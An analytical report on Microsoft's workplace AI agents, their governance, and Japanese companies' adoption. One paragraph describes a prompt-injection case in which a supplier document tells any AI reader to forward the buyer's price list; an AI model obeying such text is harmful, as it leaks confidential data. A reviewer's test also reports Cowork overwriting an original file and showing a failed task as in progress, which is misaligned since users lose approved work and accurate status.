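A company can count as a user of AI agents whether its agent looks up the travel expense policy on request or reads the mail overnight and drafts replies. The difference matters a great deal for the advice to redesign the organization, because a company has to decide what an agent that acts may do and who checks it. An agent that only answers questions leaves the work around it largely unchanged.

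### From answering questions to working unattended

Employees make the simplest agents in Agent Builder, which Microsoft introduced in September 2024. They type a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language, then choose which documents or sites the agent may consult. ASCII.jp's *自分だけのAIエージェントををサクッっと作る！ Microsoft 365 Copilot「Agent Builder」の使い方を解説* (2026), an article sponsored by a Japanese firm that helps companies use Microsoft 365, shows how to build one for salespeople. The salesperson enters rough notes from a customer conversation. In a single reply, the agent separates what the customer said from what the salesperson suspects, outlines a proposal and writes a memo for the manager. The salesperson then decides whether to send it.

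The instructions in that example forbid the agent to present prices as final. It could still do so, because language models usually, but not always, follow written instructions. A company that needs certainty has to use permissions, which other software enforces.

Copilot Studio, launched in November 2023, can also build agents that run a workflow, a series of steps that the builder puts in a fixed order. When a supplier's invoice arrives, a language model might read the amount, after which the workflow looks up the purchase order and records the invoice for payment if the two match or sends it to an accountant if they don't. In May 2026, Microsoft made "computer-using agents" generally available in Copilot Studio. These operate other programs by clicking and typing on the screen, which helps with old systems that software can't connect to any other way.

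Copilot Cowork carries out tasks without anyone laying out the steps beforehand. Microsoft first showed it in March 2026, and it uses technology from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*. Customers in Microsoft's early-access Frontier program, which is not limited to "Frontier Firms", could use it from 30 March, and it became generally available on 16 June. By November nearly 80 percent of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), though each company's use could be very light.

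Microsoft launched Scout, its always-on agent, on 2 June. It works across Teams, Outlook and the company's file stores, according to *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026). Microsoft's examples include an agent that notices an overbooked calendar and proposes changes before the week begins, and one that spots a stalled decision and drafts a message to get it moving. *What is Microsoft Scout?* (Jain, 2026) reports that, at launch, Scout was available only as a Frontier preview and was off until an administrator enabled it.

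Microsoft renamed Scout to Autopilot on 25 September, which is confusing because in June "Autopilots" was the name of the whole category and Scout was its first member. Scout relied on an app on the employee's own Windows or Mac computer, whereas Autopilot runs in the cloud and keeps working while its user is away, as Constantin (2026) explains in *‘A new OS for work’*. The user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal, and colleagues can mention it in Teams as they would a person.

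Autopilot was still in early access at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business customers. Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* on 17 November that Autopilot was beginning to reach Frontier customers. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), from the independent site Office Watch, counted 215 features in the conference's announcements, of which only 76 were generally available.

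| Agent | What starts it | Who decides the steps | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder agent | A user's question | The user, one question at a time | Available since 2024 |
| Copilot Studio workflow | An event or a user | The person who built it | Available; computer-using agents since May 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork | A user's task, or a schedule | The agent | Available since 16 June 2026 |
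| Autopilot (Scout until 25 September) | A standing goal | The agent | Early access |

### One task in Cowork

Microsoft says finance teams typically use Cowork to pull forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board. Suppose an employee at a manufacturer with three divisions asks Cowork on Monday for such a memo by Thursday. The employee tells it to compare each division's latest sales forecast with the budget and to ask the division heads to explain any gap of 5 percent or more.

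The employee types this into the Copilot app. The app may recommend moving a request this complex from Chat, which answers questions, to Cowork, and it transfers the task if the employee agrees. This first approval is easy to give because the employee is agreeing only to a slower and more expensive way of working. A Cowork task can take hours, while a Chat answer takes seconds or minutes.

Cowork then looks for the material using Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding what is relevant in a company's mail, meetings, chats and files. Spataro argues that a model needs more than access to all this, because the hard part is picking out what matters for the task, and that seems right. Here, the search should return the budget, three forecast workbooks and perhaps an email about a delayed order.

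Cowork then plans the work. It might give each division to a separate subagent, a helper process that works alongside the others, and then combine the results. Microsoft began offering subagents to Frontier customers in November, with a different model for each part where that suits the work. If Cowork needs an answer from the employee before it can continue, the task list shows "Needs your input".

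Cowork can then calculate the gaps, write the memo in Word with a table and a chart, and draft the messages to the division heads. Plugins let it work in other programs, such as a customer database or the task planner. The company's administrators decide which plugins employees may use.

A sensible company would have the agent stop before sending any message. The employee reads and corrects the memo and the drafts, then approves the messages to be sent. Cowork saves the memo in the employee's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage service, and the task list shows the job as complete.

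### How an early error spreads

Suppose one division's folder holds two forecasts, ¥4.2 billion from September and ¥3.8 billion from October, and Cowork opens the September one. The division's budget is ¥4.0 billion, so the memo shows it 5 percent ahead when the October forecast puts it 5 percent behind. If the other two divisions are exactly on their combined budget of ¥8.0 billion, the memo gives a company total of ¥12.2 billion instead of ¥11.8 billion. The board reads that the company will beat its ¥12.0 billion budget by 1.7 percent, when it should read that the company will miss it by the same amount.

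Everything after that is consistent with the wrong number, including the chart, the memo's opening sentence and the message asking the division head why sales are so strong, so an employee who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The only reliable check is to open the source file and look at its date. The division head's puzzled reply might also expose the mistake, but only if it arrives before the memo goes out.

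The request itself can cause this. "Latest" could mean the last file somebody saved or the last one management approved, and Cowork has to pick one if the employee doesn't specify. Missing information can also lead to errors. In *I tried using Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork*, Keima (2026) describes asking in July for a slide on the track record of a fictional IT company, without supplying any figures. Cowork put in 620 client companies and two percentages in the nineties. Made-up figures are fine for a fictional company, but on a real company's slide, ones that look this ordinary could easily get past a reviewer.

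Keima's other problems were small. A proposal meant to be about three pages came out at four. When Keima asked for a shorter version, Cowork tightened the margins and line spacing and saved the result over the original. Overwriting is convenient, but it could replace a version that a colleague had already approved. Another task stopped with an error because the model it needed was not on the approved list, but the task list still showed it as in progress, so someone waiting for a board memo could lose a day. Keima's employer resells Claude, which has its own Cowork that competes with Microsoft's, but Keima still found Microsoft's Cowork practical for creating documents. One person's test of a month-old product can't show how often such problems occur.

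Outsiders cause some errors. Microsoft says its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, has shown that manipulated inputs can misdirect agents. If a supplier's document contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the buyer's price list, an agent may treat this as part of its task, though a person would immediately find it suspicious. The danger is greatest when an agent can read outside material, open confidential files and send messages, and AI office assistants often do all three.

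Long tasks need checking even when the agent is good, because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error about 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). If a reviewer then catches four in five of the faulty results, the share of tasks with an unnoticed error falls from 18 percent to a little under 4 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and an agent may well find and fix some of its own mistakes.

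Errors can also continue after a task ends. Cowork can run tasks on a schedule, so it could repeat a wrong choice of folder every month. Autopilot has a memory, so a wrong entry about which manager approves contracts could affect its work for weeks before anyone found the cause.

### Why acting requires more change than answering

If an Agent Builder agent misquotes the hotel allowance, an employee might book too expensive a room, and the accounts department would reject the claim, just as it would if the employee had misread the policy. The existing check still works, and the company needs to add little more than someone to keep the agent's documents up to date.

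An agent that both books a hotel and files the expense claim may remove the step where someone would have noticed a mistake. The company therefore needs rules on what the agent may do without approval, such as whether it can spend ¥30,000 or ¥300,000, or whether it can promise a delivery date when answering a customer's complaint. Large Japanese companies generally have written rules about which rank of manager can approve which kind of decision, but an agent has no rank. The company must either set separate limits for the agent or treat everything it does as the act of a particular employee.

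A company also needs rules for checking agents' work. If an agent drafts 200 customer replies a day and a person spends three minutes on each, the checking takes ten hours, more than one employee's working day. If nobody checks, the mistakes go straight to customers. Most companies would probably require approval for payments, contracts and anything else that is hard to undo, and spot-check the rest. They would then have to reorganize some work by deciding who does the checking and what that person will stop doing.

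Microsoft Japan's advice to reorganize therefore suits some users of agents much better than others. A company whose agents answer questions about internal documents seems to have little to redesign. If many of the 87 percent use agents this way, as a low threshold for "use" would suggest, then poor organization is not yet what limits their returns. Microsoft could fairly reply that these companies should give agents more to do, but that is a reason to buy more capable agents first and reorganize afterward.

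### Identity and permissions

Autonomy also makes these products hard to sell to cautious customers. Constantin reports that Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou called the autonomy and flexibility of a long-running agent its best quality and also "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Most of the remedies are ordinary office security measures that many companies already use for people.

An agent needs an identity, which is the account it acts under. If it uses an employee's account, its actions can look like the employee's own in the records. Autopilot has a separate identity, so an administrator can tell its emails from its user's and shut it off without locking the user out. Someone then has to decide what the agent's account may access. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reports that Autopilot stays within the organization's permissions and boundaries,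 but their effectiveness depends on how well the organization has set them.

Many file permissions are poorly set. For example, someone in personnel might have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake six years ago. Few employees would ever come across it, but an agent looking for material on labor costs could find it in seconds and quote it in a memo. This would break no rule, because the employee who asked had permission to open the file. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* makes the same point about external sharing links, neglected sites and unlabeled files. Small IT teams could put off cleaning these up while long-running agents were only in preview, but they no longer can now that Cowork is generally available.

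The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. A purchasing agent should be able to read supplier contracts but not personnel files. Companies can also give documents sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", which the software enforces. According to Microsoft, custom agents that use Work IQ respect existing permissions and labels.

According to ChatAI's *Microsoft Makes Copilot Cowork Generally Available to Microsoft 365 Customers*, Cowork was released with support for audit logs and legal searches of company records, but not for data loss prevention, which blocks sensitive material such as card numbers from leaving the company. That support was to come later. A company that relied on data loss prevention for email couldn't assume in June that it also covered Cowork.

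### Registers, owners and records

A company can't control agents it doesn't know about, so it needs a register of every agent, its purpose, the data it uses, what it can do and who is responsible for it. Microsoft sells a product for this called Agent 365, which it describes as a way to observe, govern and secure agents and promotes as a solution to "agent sprawl". The sprawl is a real problem, and Microsoft's own easy-to-use tools are one cause of it.

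Santen Pharmaceutical's staff have made more than 4,000 agents. Reviewing each one for even 15 minutes would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. A company with that many agents would do better to closely review only those that can send or delete data, spend money, or open sensitive files, and to let the others expire unless somebody renews them.

Each agent also needs a named owner. Large Japanese companies commonly move staff between departments every few years, often in April. The person who made an agent for the expense rules may have moved to another department by the time the rules change, leaving the agent to quote the old ones. The register should list a current employee or post as the owner of each agent, and employees who change jobs should hand over their agents along with their other work.

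Activity records help a company find out what happened, and they are easiest to use with a fixed workflow. Collab365's *Microsoft releases Copilot Cowork for general use* notes that users of Power Automate, Microsoft's older automation tool, could see, test and repair the steps, and that failures stayed visible in the run history. Cowork may choose different steps each time, which makes it much harder to test beforehand. In the earlier board memo example, the log would correctly record that Cowork opened the September file and that the task finished, but it would not show a failure.

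Companies can also control agents with spending limits. On top of the Copilot license, Microsoft charges for Cowork in one-cent credits, and the number of credits depends on the models, data retrieval, tools and running time a task uses, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* (2026). A monthly cap of $50 therefore stops an agent after 5,000 credits, whether or not its work is useful. Chris Regan, who runs a Microsoft reseller in New Jersey, told Millward that some users, including people nobody would have expected, hit their quota a week into the month and kept asking for more. Those requests give managers a chance to ask what the agent is being used for.

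### How many companies have controls

According to *Cyber Pulse*, the Microsoft security report that also contains the company's Fortune 500 figure, only 47 percent of organizations had security controls specifically for generative AI, and 29 percent of employees reported using agents for work without their employer's approval.

Microsoft's summary describes the sample as 1,725 data security leaders in several countries, surveyed in 2025. They are a suitable sample for the 47 percent figure because they should know what controls their organizations have. But the question covered generative AI in general, so a company could be in the 47 percent because it filters what staff paste into a chatbot, even if it has no rules for agents. A company in the other 53 percent might still have ordinary permissions and logs that limit what an agent can do.

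The 29 percent figure is harder to interpret. The note on method lists only the security leaders and Microsoft's usage records as sources, with no survey of employees at large. Usage records from Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can't show whether a person admits to using an unapproved tool. Perhaps the security leaders were describing their own behavior or estimating their staff's, but neither would measure how many ordinary employees use unapproved tools. The summary gives no separate figures for Japan, and the survey predates both Cowork and Scout. Microsoft also sells the controls that it reports companies lack.

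The recommendations accompanying these figures are conventional and mostly sound: a central view of all agents, access limited to what each agent needs, real-time monitoring, built-in security protections, and controls that work across suppliers' platforms. The last matters because a register limited to Microsoft's agents would miss any that staff built with a competitor's tools.

### Microsoft's promise of transparency

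At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft presented trust as part of its strategy for agents. Chief executive Satya Nadella said organizations should keep the initiative in how they use and learn from AI while building trust, as 조 (2026) reported in *MS, AI 에이전트로 기업 혁신 가속…이그나이트서 '프런티어 생태계' 공개*. A week later, クラウド Watch's *Copilotは「仕事のOS」に AI時代の戦略を敷いたMicrosoft* (2026) described the approach in its subtitle as trust through "control" and "transparency".

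Control is fairly well defined here because a customer can check whether an agent respects a permission or stops for approval. Transparency is vaguer. Microsoft already offers a little of it, as employees can see how many credits they have used, and in Keima's test Cowork showed that it had searched the web and found 13 results. Neither would have helped the finance employee, who needed the memo to show, next to each figure, which file it came from and when that file was last changed.

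The word also doesn't specify who can see the information. A log that a customer's administrators can search helps that customer investigate a mistake, but it doesn't help a company that is still deciding whether to buy and wants to know how often Cowork gets tasks like the board memo wrong.

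## What Japanese companies changed when they introduced agents

クラウド Watch's summary of the July post mentions examples from unnamed customers and from Microsoft Japan's own offices. Other publications describe how the drug maker Santen, the electronics group NEC and the IT services company SCSK introduced agents, and how the brokerage Daiwa Securities agreed to work on them with Microsoft Japan. Nearly all of this material comes from the companies themselves or from Microsoft, and very little of it compares results before and after agents were introduced.

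### How Santen spread its agents

Santen specializes in eye medicines, sells them in more than 60 countries and has roughly 4,000 employees. It is one of the best-documented Japanese users of Microsoft's agents, but it is probably not among the companies behind the 87 percent figure because it wasn't in the Nikkei 225 as of late 2025.

Microsoft's *【対談 参天製薬×日本マイクロソフト】マイクロソフトの生成 AI 技術が貢献する製薬 DX の未来* (2025), a conversation between three Santen managers and a Microsoft Japan employee, describes a fairly cautious start. Santen began testing Microsoft 365 Copilot in April 2024, when an in-house chatbot built on Microsoft's cloud still gave better answers. It officially adopted Copilot that September with 300 licenses, 100 for IT staff and 200 for people chosen by the IT contacts in the business departments. A year later there were 600 users. In October 2025 Santen gave Copilot to every employee,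 about two years earlier than planned.

Santen's executives, all of whom had already used Copilot, agreed to the full rollout at a management meeting. The chief digital and information officer had used staff interviews and data from Microsoft to predict an adequate return, but regarded such figures on their own as armchair theory and wanted concrete results, such as relief from labor shortages and bringing outsourced work back in-house. Santen's product manager for generative AI expects sales to rise in the long run as employees become more capable, but finds the link hard to explain, so discussions tend to return to cutting costs. The Microsoft Japan employee replied that return on investment matters, but that the decision ultimately depends on whether executives think the product is good. Many companies probably buy software this way, so a rollout to all staff is not in itself evidence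 that the software earns back its cost.

Until the autumn of 2025, one team at Santen both developed the company's generative AI services and encouraged people to use them. In November 2025 Santen set up a separate unit to encourage use. It also asked department heads to appoint "ambassadors", employees who promote AI within their own departments, because a central team could not keep every department up to date.

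Takesue (武末有香), who leads Santen's digital innovation team, explained the reasoning to reporters a year later, according to IT Leaders. IT departments used to define the uses, write the manual and hand both to business departments. Takesue argues that generative AI changes too quickly for that, so all employees have to learn, experiment and share what they find. Santen therefore gave its business departments a way to build agents themselves, with help from IT, and those departments have built most of the company's 4,000-odd agents.

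A department head who appoints an ambassador takes on part of a job that IT used to do, and the ambassador takes on a new duty, presumably on top of their ordinary work. If 50 ambassadors each spent two hours a week helping colleagues, that would total 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs, which Santen should subtract from any time the agents save.

Santen reorganized how its employees learn to make and use agents, which is different from reorganizing the work the agents are meant to help with. For example, an ambassador can show colleagues in accounting how to build an agent without anyone changing how the company approves invoices. IT Leaders describes Santen as still trying to change how people work across the company.

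### Rehearsing conversations with doctors

Santen mainly sells prescription medicines, so its sales representatives spend much of their time talking to doctors. Takesue told Microsoft that representatives used to plan their approach to each doctor partly by instinct. Santen wants them to keep using their instinct but also to draw on data.

The agent that Santen showed reporters in November 2026 lets representatives practice conversations with doctors. Suppose a representative expects an eye doctor to ask why a new glaucoma drop is better than the one patients already use. The representative gives an answer, the agent objects as the doctor might, and the representative tries again. Representatives can practice this way the night before a visit, without having to find a colleague or manager with the time and patience to help, and without anyone else hearing their bad attempts.

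This is a sensible use of a language model, since a clumsy reply from the simulated doctor does no harm. The main danger is that a representative learns a false claim about a medicine from the agent and repeats it to a real doctor, so someone who knows the products has to keep checking the agent's material.

The same representative still visits the same doctor, and gives better answers if the practice works. The change would be closer to a redesign if managers stopped running practice sessions and used the time to join more visits, or if Santen used the rehearsals to decide who was ready to present a new product.

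Santen could test the agent fairly easily by giving it to half of its representatives, chosen at random, and three months later having assessors who don't know who used it score everyone in a practice conversation. Counting rehearsals would measure only how popular the agent is.

Santen's other published examples are also modest. One employee used Agent Builder to make an agent that reads the employee's own Outlook folder and drafts replies based on earlier correspondence, which is useful but only serves one person. On its website, Santen lists "Ganta-kun", an agent that handles inquiries about running an ophthalmology practice. Santen also says there that employees are "now freed from routine tasks" thanks to Copilot. But in December 2025, two months after the rollout, Santen's product manager acknowledged that people in some kinds of jobs had not yet felt any benefit.

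### How many of Santen's agents are in regular use

People have made 4,000 agents in total, about one per employee, but far fewer could be in regular use. If people made nearly all of them after the October 2025 rollout, they made roughly 300 a month, which is easy to believe because making one can take a few minutes.

Santen has reported high activity rates for Copilot, but an active Copilot user may never open an agent. More than 90 percent of its license holders were active from the beginning, and in the year to September 2025 the rate was nearly always above 95 percent. Those users numbered at most 600, about 15 percent of the staff. Many worked in IT or had been picked by their department, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average.

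Even if Santen's employees use agents heavily, many of the agents probably have no regular user. If each of 4,000 employees regularly uses three agents, there are 12,000 pairings of an employee with an agent. If 20 popular agents account for 9,000 of those pairings, only 3,000 are left for the other 3,980 agents, so at least 980 agents have no regular user. It's fine to drop an agent made for a week's project, but idle agents shouldn't count toward how much the company relies on agents. The number of agents with at least five users in a given week would be much more informative than the number ever made.

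The subtitle of the IT Leaders article also credits Santen's approach with saving 61 minutes a day and reducing outsourcing costs. Both results presumably come from Santen's presentation. The subtitle doesn't specify whose time was saved, what the saving was measured against, or whether it came from agents or from Copilot in general.

It matters a lot how many employees save 61 minutes, which is almost 13 percent of an eight-hour day. If all 4,000 did, Santen would save about 4,070 hours a day, the working time of more than 500 people, and the effect should be visible in overtime, hiring or the number of doctors visited. If only a group of keen users did, the figure could be accurate and still mean little for the company.

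Estimates of time saved also depend on the method. People often overestimate their own savings, and they may forget to subtract the time they spend checking the output. Software can estimate savings by counting a standard number of minutes for each recorded action, such as a meeting summary, so the result depends mostly on the number chosen.

The reduction in outsourcing costs is more promising as evidence, even without an amount. Santen's chief digital and information officer had named bringing outsourced work in-house as a goal a year earlier, so the company didn't simply search for whatever had improved. Outsourcing costs can also be compared with the previous year's invoices. If employees now do work that a contractor used to do, that change is also a small redesign.

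### NEC's sales meetings

NEC, a Nikkei 225 company, has gone further toward redesign, at least in its plans. *人間はゴールを決めることに集中 NECが進めるAIエージェント時代の組織改革*, an apparently sponsored feature in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, reports that NEC treats fiscal 2025 as the phase when people used AI and fiscal 2026 as the phase when AI does the work itself.

Kenichi Wakabayashi (若林健一), who heads AI transformation in NEC's corporate IT division, found that the earlier approach had clear limits. Some employees could use AI well and others couldn't, and individual gains did not add up to enough for the company as a whole. The admission is notable because Wakabayashi set up NEC's generative AI training program in 2023. However, it is a manager's judgment, not a measurement, and NEC itself sells AI systems and advice.

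Wakabayashi's explanation is that a person has to start each step. An employee has AI do research, reads the result, asks for a document, has another AI review it and asks for corrections. Each step is faster, but the work stops whenever the employee is in a meeting or on vacation.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job has four steps of one hour each and waits six hours in somebody's inbox between steps. It takes 22 hours in total (4 + 3 × 6). If AI cuts each step to six minutes, the job still takes 18.4 hours, a saving of 16 percent. If the waits are also removed, it takes 24 minutes. Most of the possible gain in speed therefore comes from changing the process. The waits don't necessarily waste working time, though, because employees can do other work during those 18 hours.

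NEC has begun applying this idea to sales meetings. Before each visit, its salespeople used to research the customer's business, the problems of its industry and NEC's past contacts with the customer. How well they did this depended on how experienced and how busy they were. Now the visit's entry in the sales system starts the research automatically. The software identifies the customer, looks up key people and likely problems, and creates an AI that the salesperson takes to the meeting, where it records the conversation for use in later proposals.

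Preparation no longer depends on whether a salesperson finds time for it. It becomes more important to enter visits promptly in the sales system, because an unregistered visit gets no preparation. Salespeople still talk to the customer and make the final decisions. But a mistake, such as confusing two customers with similar names, may go unnoticed until the meeting.

NEC was only starting to use this system, so it was too early to report a result. A useful result would compare the share of meetings that lead to an order before and after the system was introduced, or between sales teams with and without it.

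NEC's feature also describes AI copies of its president and other executives that take part in meetings, and one of the copies commented during the interview. Compared with sales preparation, it is harder to see which task the copies take over or who would be responsible for their advice.

### SCSK and Daiwa Securities

*SCSK expands external AI agent service through Microsoft 365 Copilot adoption* (Microsoft, 2025), a customer story of 13 October, describes a trial of Copilot with 7,000 licenses at SCSK. The company provides IT services for the Sumitomo Corporation group and others. Over three months, it developed agents that check proposals and other sales work.

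Such an agent can add to a process or replace part of it. If a senior colleague still reads every proposal, the agent is an extra check that may improve the proposals without saving time. If the colleague reads only the proposals the agent flags, the company saves time but has to decide who is responsible when the agent misses an error. Microsoft's summary reports better quality and productivity without a figure, and this description fits the first arrangement at least as well as the second.

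The story's title suggests that SCSK wants to use what it learns from the project to sell agent services to other companies, so it gains from a favorable account of the trial almost as much as Microsoft does.

Daiwa Securities is at an earlier stage. On 21 August 2025, in *大和証券と日本マイクロソフトが戦略的枠組み締結*, Microsoft Japan (2025) announced a strategic agreement under which the brokerage would use agents to help maximize the value of its customers' assets. This is a plan and doesn't show that any task has changed.

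The goal would also be hard to measure, because customers' assets rise and fall with the market whatever their broker does. If their portfolios grew by 10 percent in a year when the market grew by 12 percent, Daiwa could accurately report growth after introducing agents, even though the customers would have done better in an index fund. Daiwa would need to compare the after-fee returns of customers whose advisers used agents with those of similar customers whose advisers didn't.

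The parent companies of SCSK and Daiwa Securities were in the Nikkei 225 in late 2025, but the two subsidiaries were not. If Microsoft Japan counts subsidiaries' use of agents, SCSK's agents alone could have put its parent, Sumitomo Corporation, among the 87 percent.

### Microsoft Japan's own use

Microsoft Japan has published examples of how its own employees work with Copilot. The booklet *Microsoft 365 Copilot 活用ベスト プラクティス集* collects entries from an internal contest and arranges them by role, such as manager, salesperson or IT specialist.

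One employee used Copilot to write up discussions quickly during a tour of the overseas head office. Another used its summaries to follow a fast debate in English and improve at the language. Others got feedback on a talk, caught up on study sessions they had missed, or let Copilot make awkward suggestions about how a meeting was run. People may take criticism of a meeting better from software than from a junior colleague.

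All of these are examples of individuals using an assistant. None of them requires an agent or changes the meetings, study sessions or reporting lines. Microsoft published them to help customers promote Copilot among their own staff, and they suit that purpose well, but they are not relevant evidence for reorganizing a company around agents.

Better examples from Microsoft Japan would still not show what other companies can expect, because its employees know the products unusually well, have colleagues who can fix problems, and work for a company that wants to be seen using what it sells.

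### Which companies redesigned the work

The table sorts the cases by whether the company changed the work itself.

| Company | In the Nikkei 225 (late 2025) | Task | Result, and who reported it | Added or redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santen | No | Rehearsing sales talks, answering inquiries, drafting replies | 61 minutes a day and lower outsourcing costs; IT Leaders, presumably from the company | Mostly added |
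| NEC | Yes | Preparing and recording sales meetings | Too early; the company describes the process | Redesigned, just starting |
| SCSK | Only its parent | Checking proposals | Better quality and productivity, no figure; Microsoft | Probably added |
| Daiwa Securities | Only its parent | Helping customers' assets grow | Too early; Microsoft Japan announced the plan | Can't be sorted yet |
| Microsoft Japan | No | Minutes, summaries and feedback, with Copilot | Individual examples; Microsoft | Added |

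NEC has the clearest redesign but no result. The insurer Meiji Yasuda's planned sales agents would also be a redesign if the company goes ahead. Santen has the most specific result, but it mostly added agents to existing work. These cases therefore offer little support for the claim that redesign is what makes agents worthwhile, though they aren't evidence against it either.

### Why customer stories can't show what is typical

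Microsoft chooses customer stories that went well. Microsoft's *AI で日本を変革* (June 2025), for example, presented five Japanese companies as being at the forefront of innovation but did not report how many others tried the same thing and gave up.

Microsoft Japan also runs the Copilot Cup, a contest where organizations present how they have used Copilot. ASCII.jp's *テーマは Copilot で営業変革！ 「第2回 Microsoft 365 Copilot Cup」レポート* (2026), an article supplied by Softcreate, a reseller that took part, describes the second contest, held in November 2025. Ten organizations presented, and the six judging criteria included practical effectiveness, measurable impact and persuasive presentation. Those criteria are reasonable for a contest, but they favor entrants that report large gains and have good speakers.

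This kind of selection can greatly distort the picture even if everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 customers measure how much time Copilot saves per employee, and their results follow a bell curve with an average of 10 minutes a day and a standard deviation of 15 minutes. About a quarter of the customers would find they had lost time. The ten best would report savings of about 50 minutes on average, five times the typical figure, and they would be the natural choice to feature at an event or on a website.

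Some of that would be luck. If half of the variation between customers came from measurement error, such as an unusually quiet month, the same ten customers would average only about 30 minutes in a second measurement, which vendors rarely publish.

Stories about successful companies are also a poor guide to why they succeeded. If 80 percent of all customers appoint ambassadors, about 80 percent of success stories will feature ambassadors even if they make no difference. To tell whether ambassadors help, we would also need to know how many unsuccessful companies had them. The same applies to redesign, and companies whose reorganizations failed are unlikely to volunteer to discuss them at a press briefing.

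Customer stories still show that something is possible and how a company did it. Santen's account of its ambassadors could save another company some trial and error. To show what is typical, Microsoft Japan could draw ten names at random from the 195 or 196 companies it counted and publish what each does with agents, including those that do very little.

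## Whether redesigning the organization produces the value

Santen reported time savings after mostly adding agents to existing work, while NEC redesigned its sales meetings but had no results yet. Cases like these can't show whether the value of agents comes from redesigning the organization. Economists, consultants and Microsoft have studied much larger groups of workers and companies, but few of them measured redesign directly.

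### The bottleneck argument

When work passes through several people, speeding up one step helps little if the approvals, handovers and roles around it stay the same. A hypothetical sales proposal might take 10 working days, with 2 spent on drafting and 8 spent waiting for approval. An agent that halves the drafting time would save 1 day, or 10 percent, and even one that drafted instantly would save only 20 percent. Halving the wait instead would save 4 days, or 40 percent.

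If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by a fraction p × (1 − 1/s). Computer designers call this relationship Amdahl's law. Drafting is a fifth of the total here, so an agent that drafts faster can save at most 20% of the time, and any larger saving has to come from the other steps.

The example fits many large Japanese companies, where a proposal often passes from manager to manager for approval, a practice called *ringi* (稟議). A company could shorten the wait by having the managers read the proposal at the same time, or by letting a section chief approve small contracts alone. It could have made either change in 2015 without an agent. This complicates Microsoft's claim, because the time saved would come from changing the approval process.

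Agents can make an existing bottleneck worse, though, which strengthens the case for redesign. Suppose a manager can review 10 proposals a day and the staff write 10. If agents help the staff write 12, the backlog grows by 2 a day. After 20 working days, 40 proposals are waiting, or four days' work for the manager.

The result also depends on whether the company wants speed or lower labor costs, because waiting uses almost no working time. If an employee spends 16 hours drafting and the managers spend 2 hours reading, halving the drafting time saves 8 of the 18 working hours, or 44 percent, while halving the waiting time saves none. A company that is short of staff may get most of what it wants from the agent alone.

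Redesign also matters less when one person does the whole task. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), an analyst report, argues that the organization is now the bottleneck, but it also cites contrary evidence from a study of 5,172 customer-support workers. AI assistance raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. Support workers handle many problems from start to finish, so fewer handovers delay them.

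### The Frontier Firm

Microsoft turned the bottleneck argument into a model of a whole company, the Frontier Firm, in its Work Trend Index of April 2025. The index drew on 31,000 workers in 31 countries, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *2025 the year the frontier firm is born* (2025). Microsoft predicted that every organization would be on its way to becoming a Frontier Firm within two to five years. That prediction is hard to prove wrong because "on its way" is so vague.

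A year later, Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) predicted that companies building a new operating model now would learn faster than their competitors and become harder to catch. The same post then introduced new features for Copilot Cowork. Companies have not used agents for long enough to test the prediction.

Microsoft has also attached the word "Frontier" to several different measurements. Microsoft's *The AI Decision Brief* reports that the research firm IDC, in work Microsoft sponsored, rated 22 percent of organizations as "Frontier-ready". The 2026 Work Trend Index puts 19 percent of workers in a "Frontier" zone and calls 16 percent "Frontier Professionals". None of these figures is a count of Frontier Firms, so they can't show whether such companies are becoming more common or earning more.

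Outside estimates of how companies are doing vary widely. The Letter Two's *68% of Companies Use AI* (2025), which reports on the IDC research, discusses that research alongside an MIT study that claimed 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Microsoft's representative suggested that the MIT study misses part of AI's impact. Even a high failure rate wouldn't refute the redesign claim, since Microsoft could blame the failures on organizations that hadn't changed.

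### Where the 67 percent comes from

Microsoft's main evidence is its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, which attributes 67 percent of AI's impact to organizational factors and 32 percent to individual ones. The research firm Edelman Data x Intelligence ran the survey online between February and April 2026, questioning 2,000 knowledge workers in each of ten countries, including Japan. All 20,000 used generative AI for work at least occasionally.

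The "Impact" score combines answers to ten questions about what AI does for the respondent. Microsoft lists outcomes such as being more creative, producing better first drafts, doing high-value work, feeling in control, having better career prospects and being more likely to stay with the employer. The score doesn't include sales, costs or measured time.

Microsoft's analysts then tried to predict each person's impact score from 29 factors, of which 10 described the workplace, 9 the individual and 10 the person's background, such as industry and job level. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To find out how much a factor mattered, they shuffled its values among the respondents and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table lists the strongest factors, with the top one set to 100. The figures come from the Korean edition of Microsoft's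 report.

| Factor | Type | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's AI culture | Organizational | 100 |
| Talent practices | Organizational | 43 |
| Manager support | Organizational | 43 |
| AI mindset | Individual | 42 |
| Intrinsic motivation | Individual | 17 |
| Work readiness for AI | Individual | 15 |
| Concerns about AI in the organization | Organizational | 12 |
| Team AI practices | Organizational | 11 |
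| AI in performance evaluation | Organizational | 10 |

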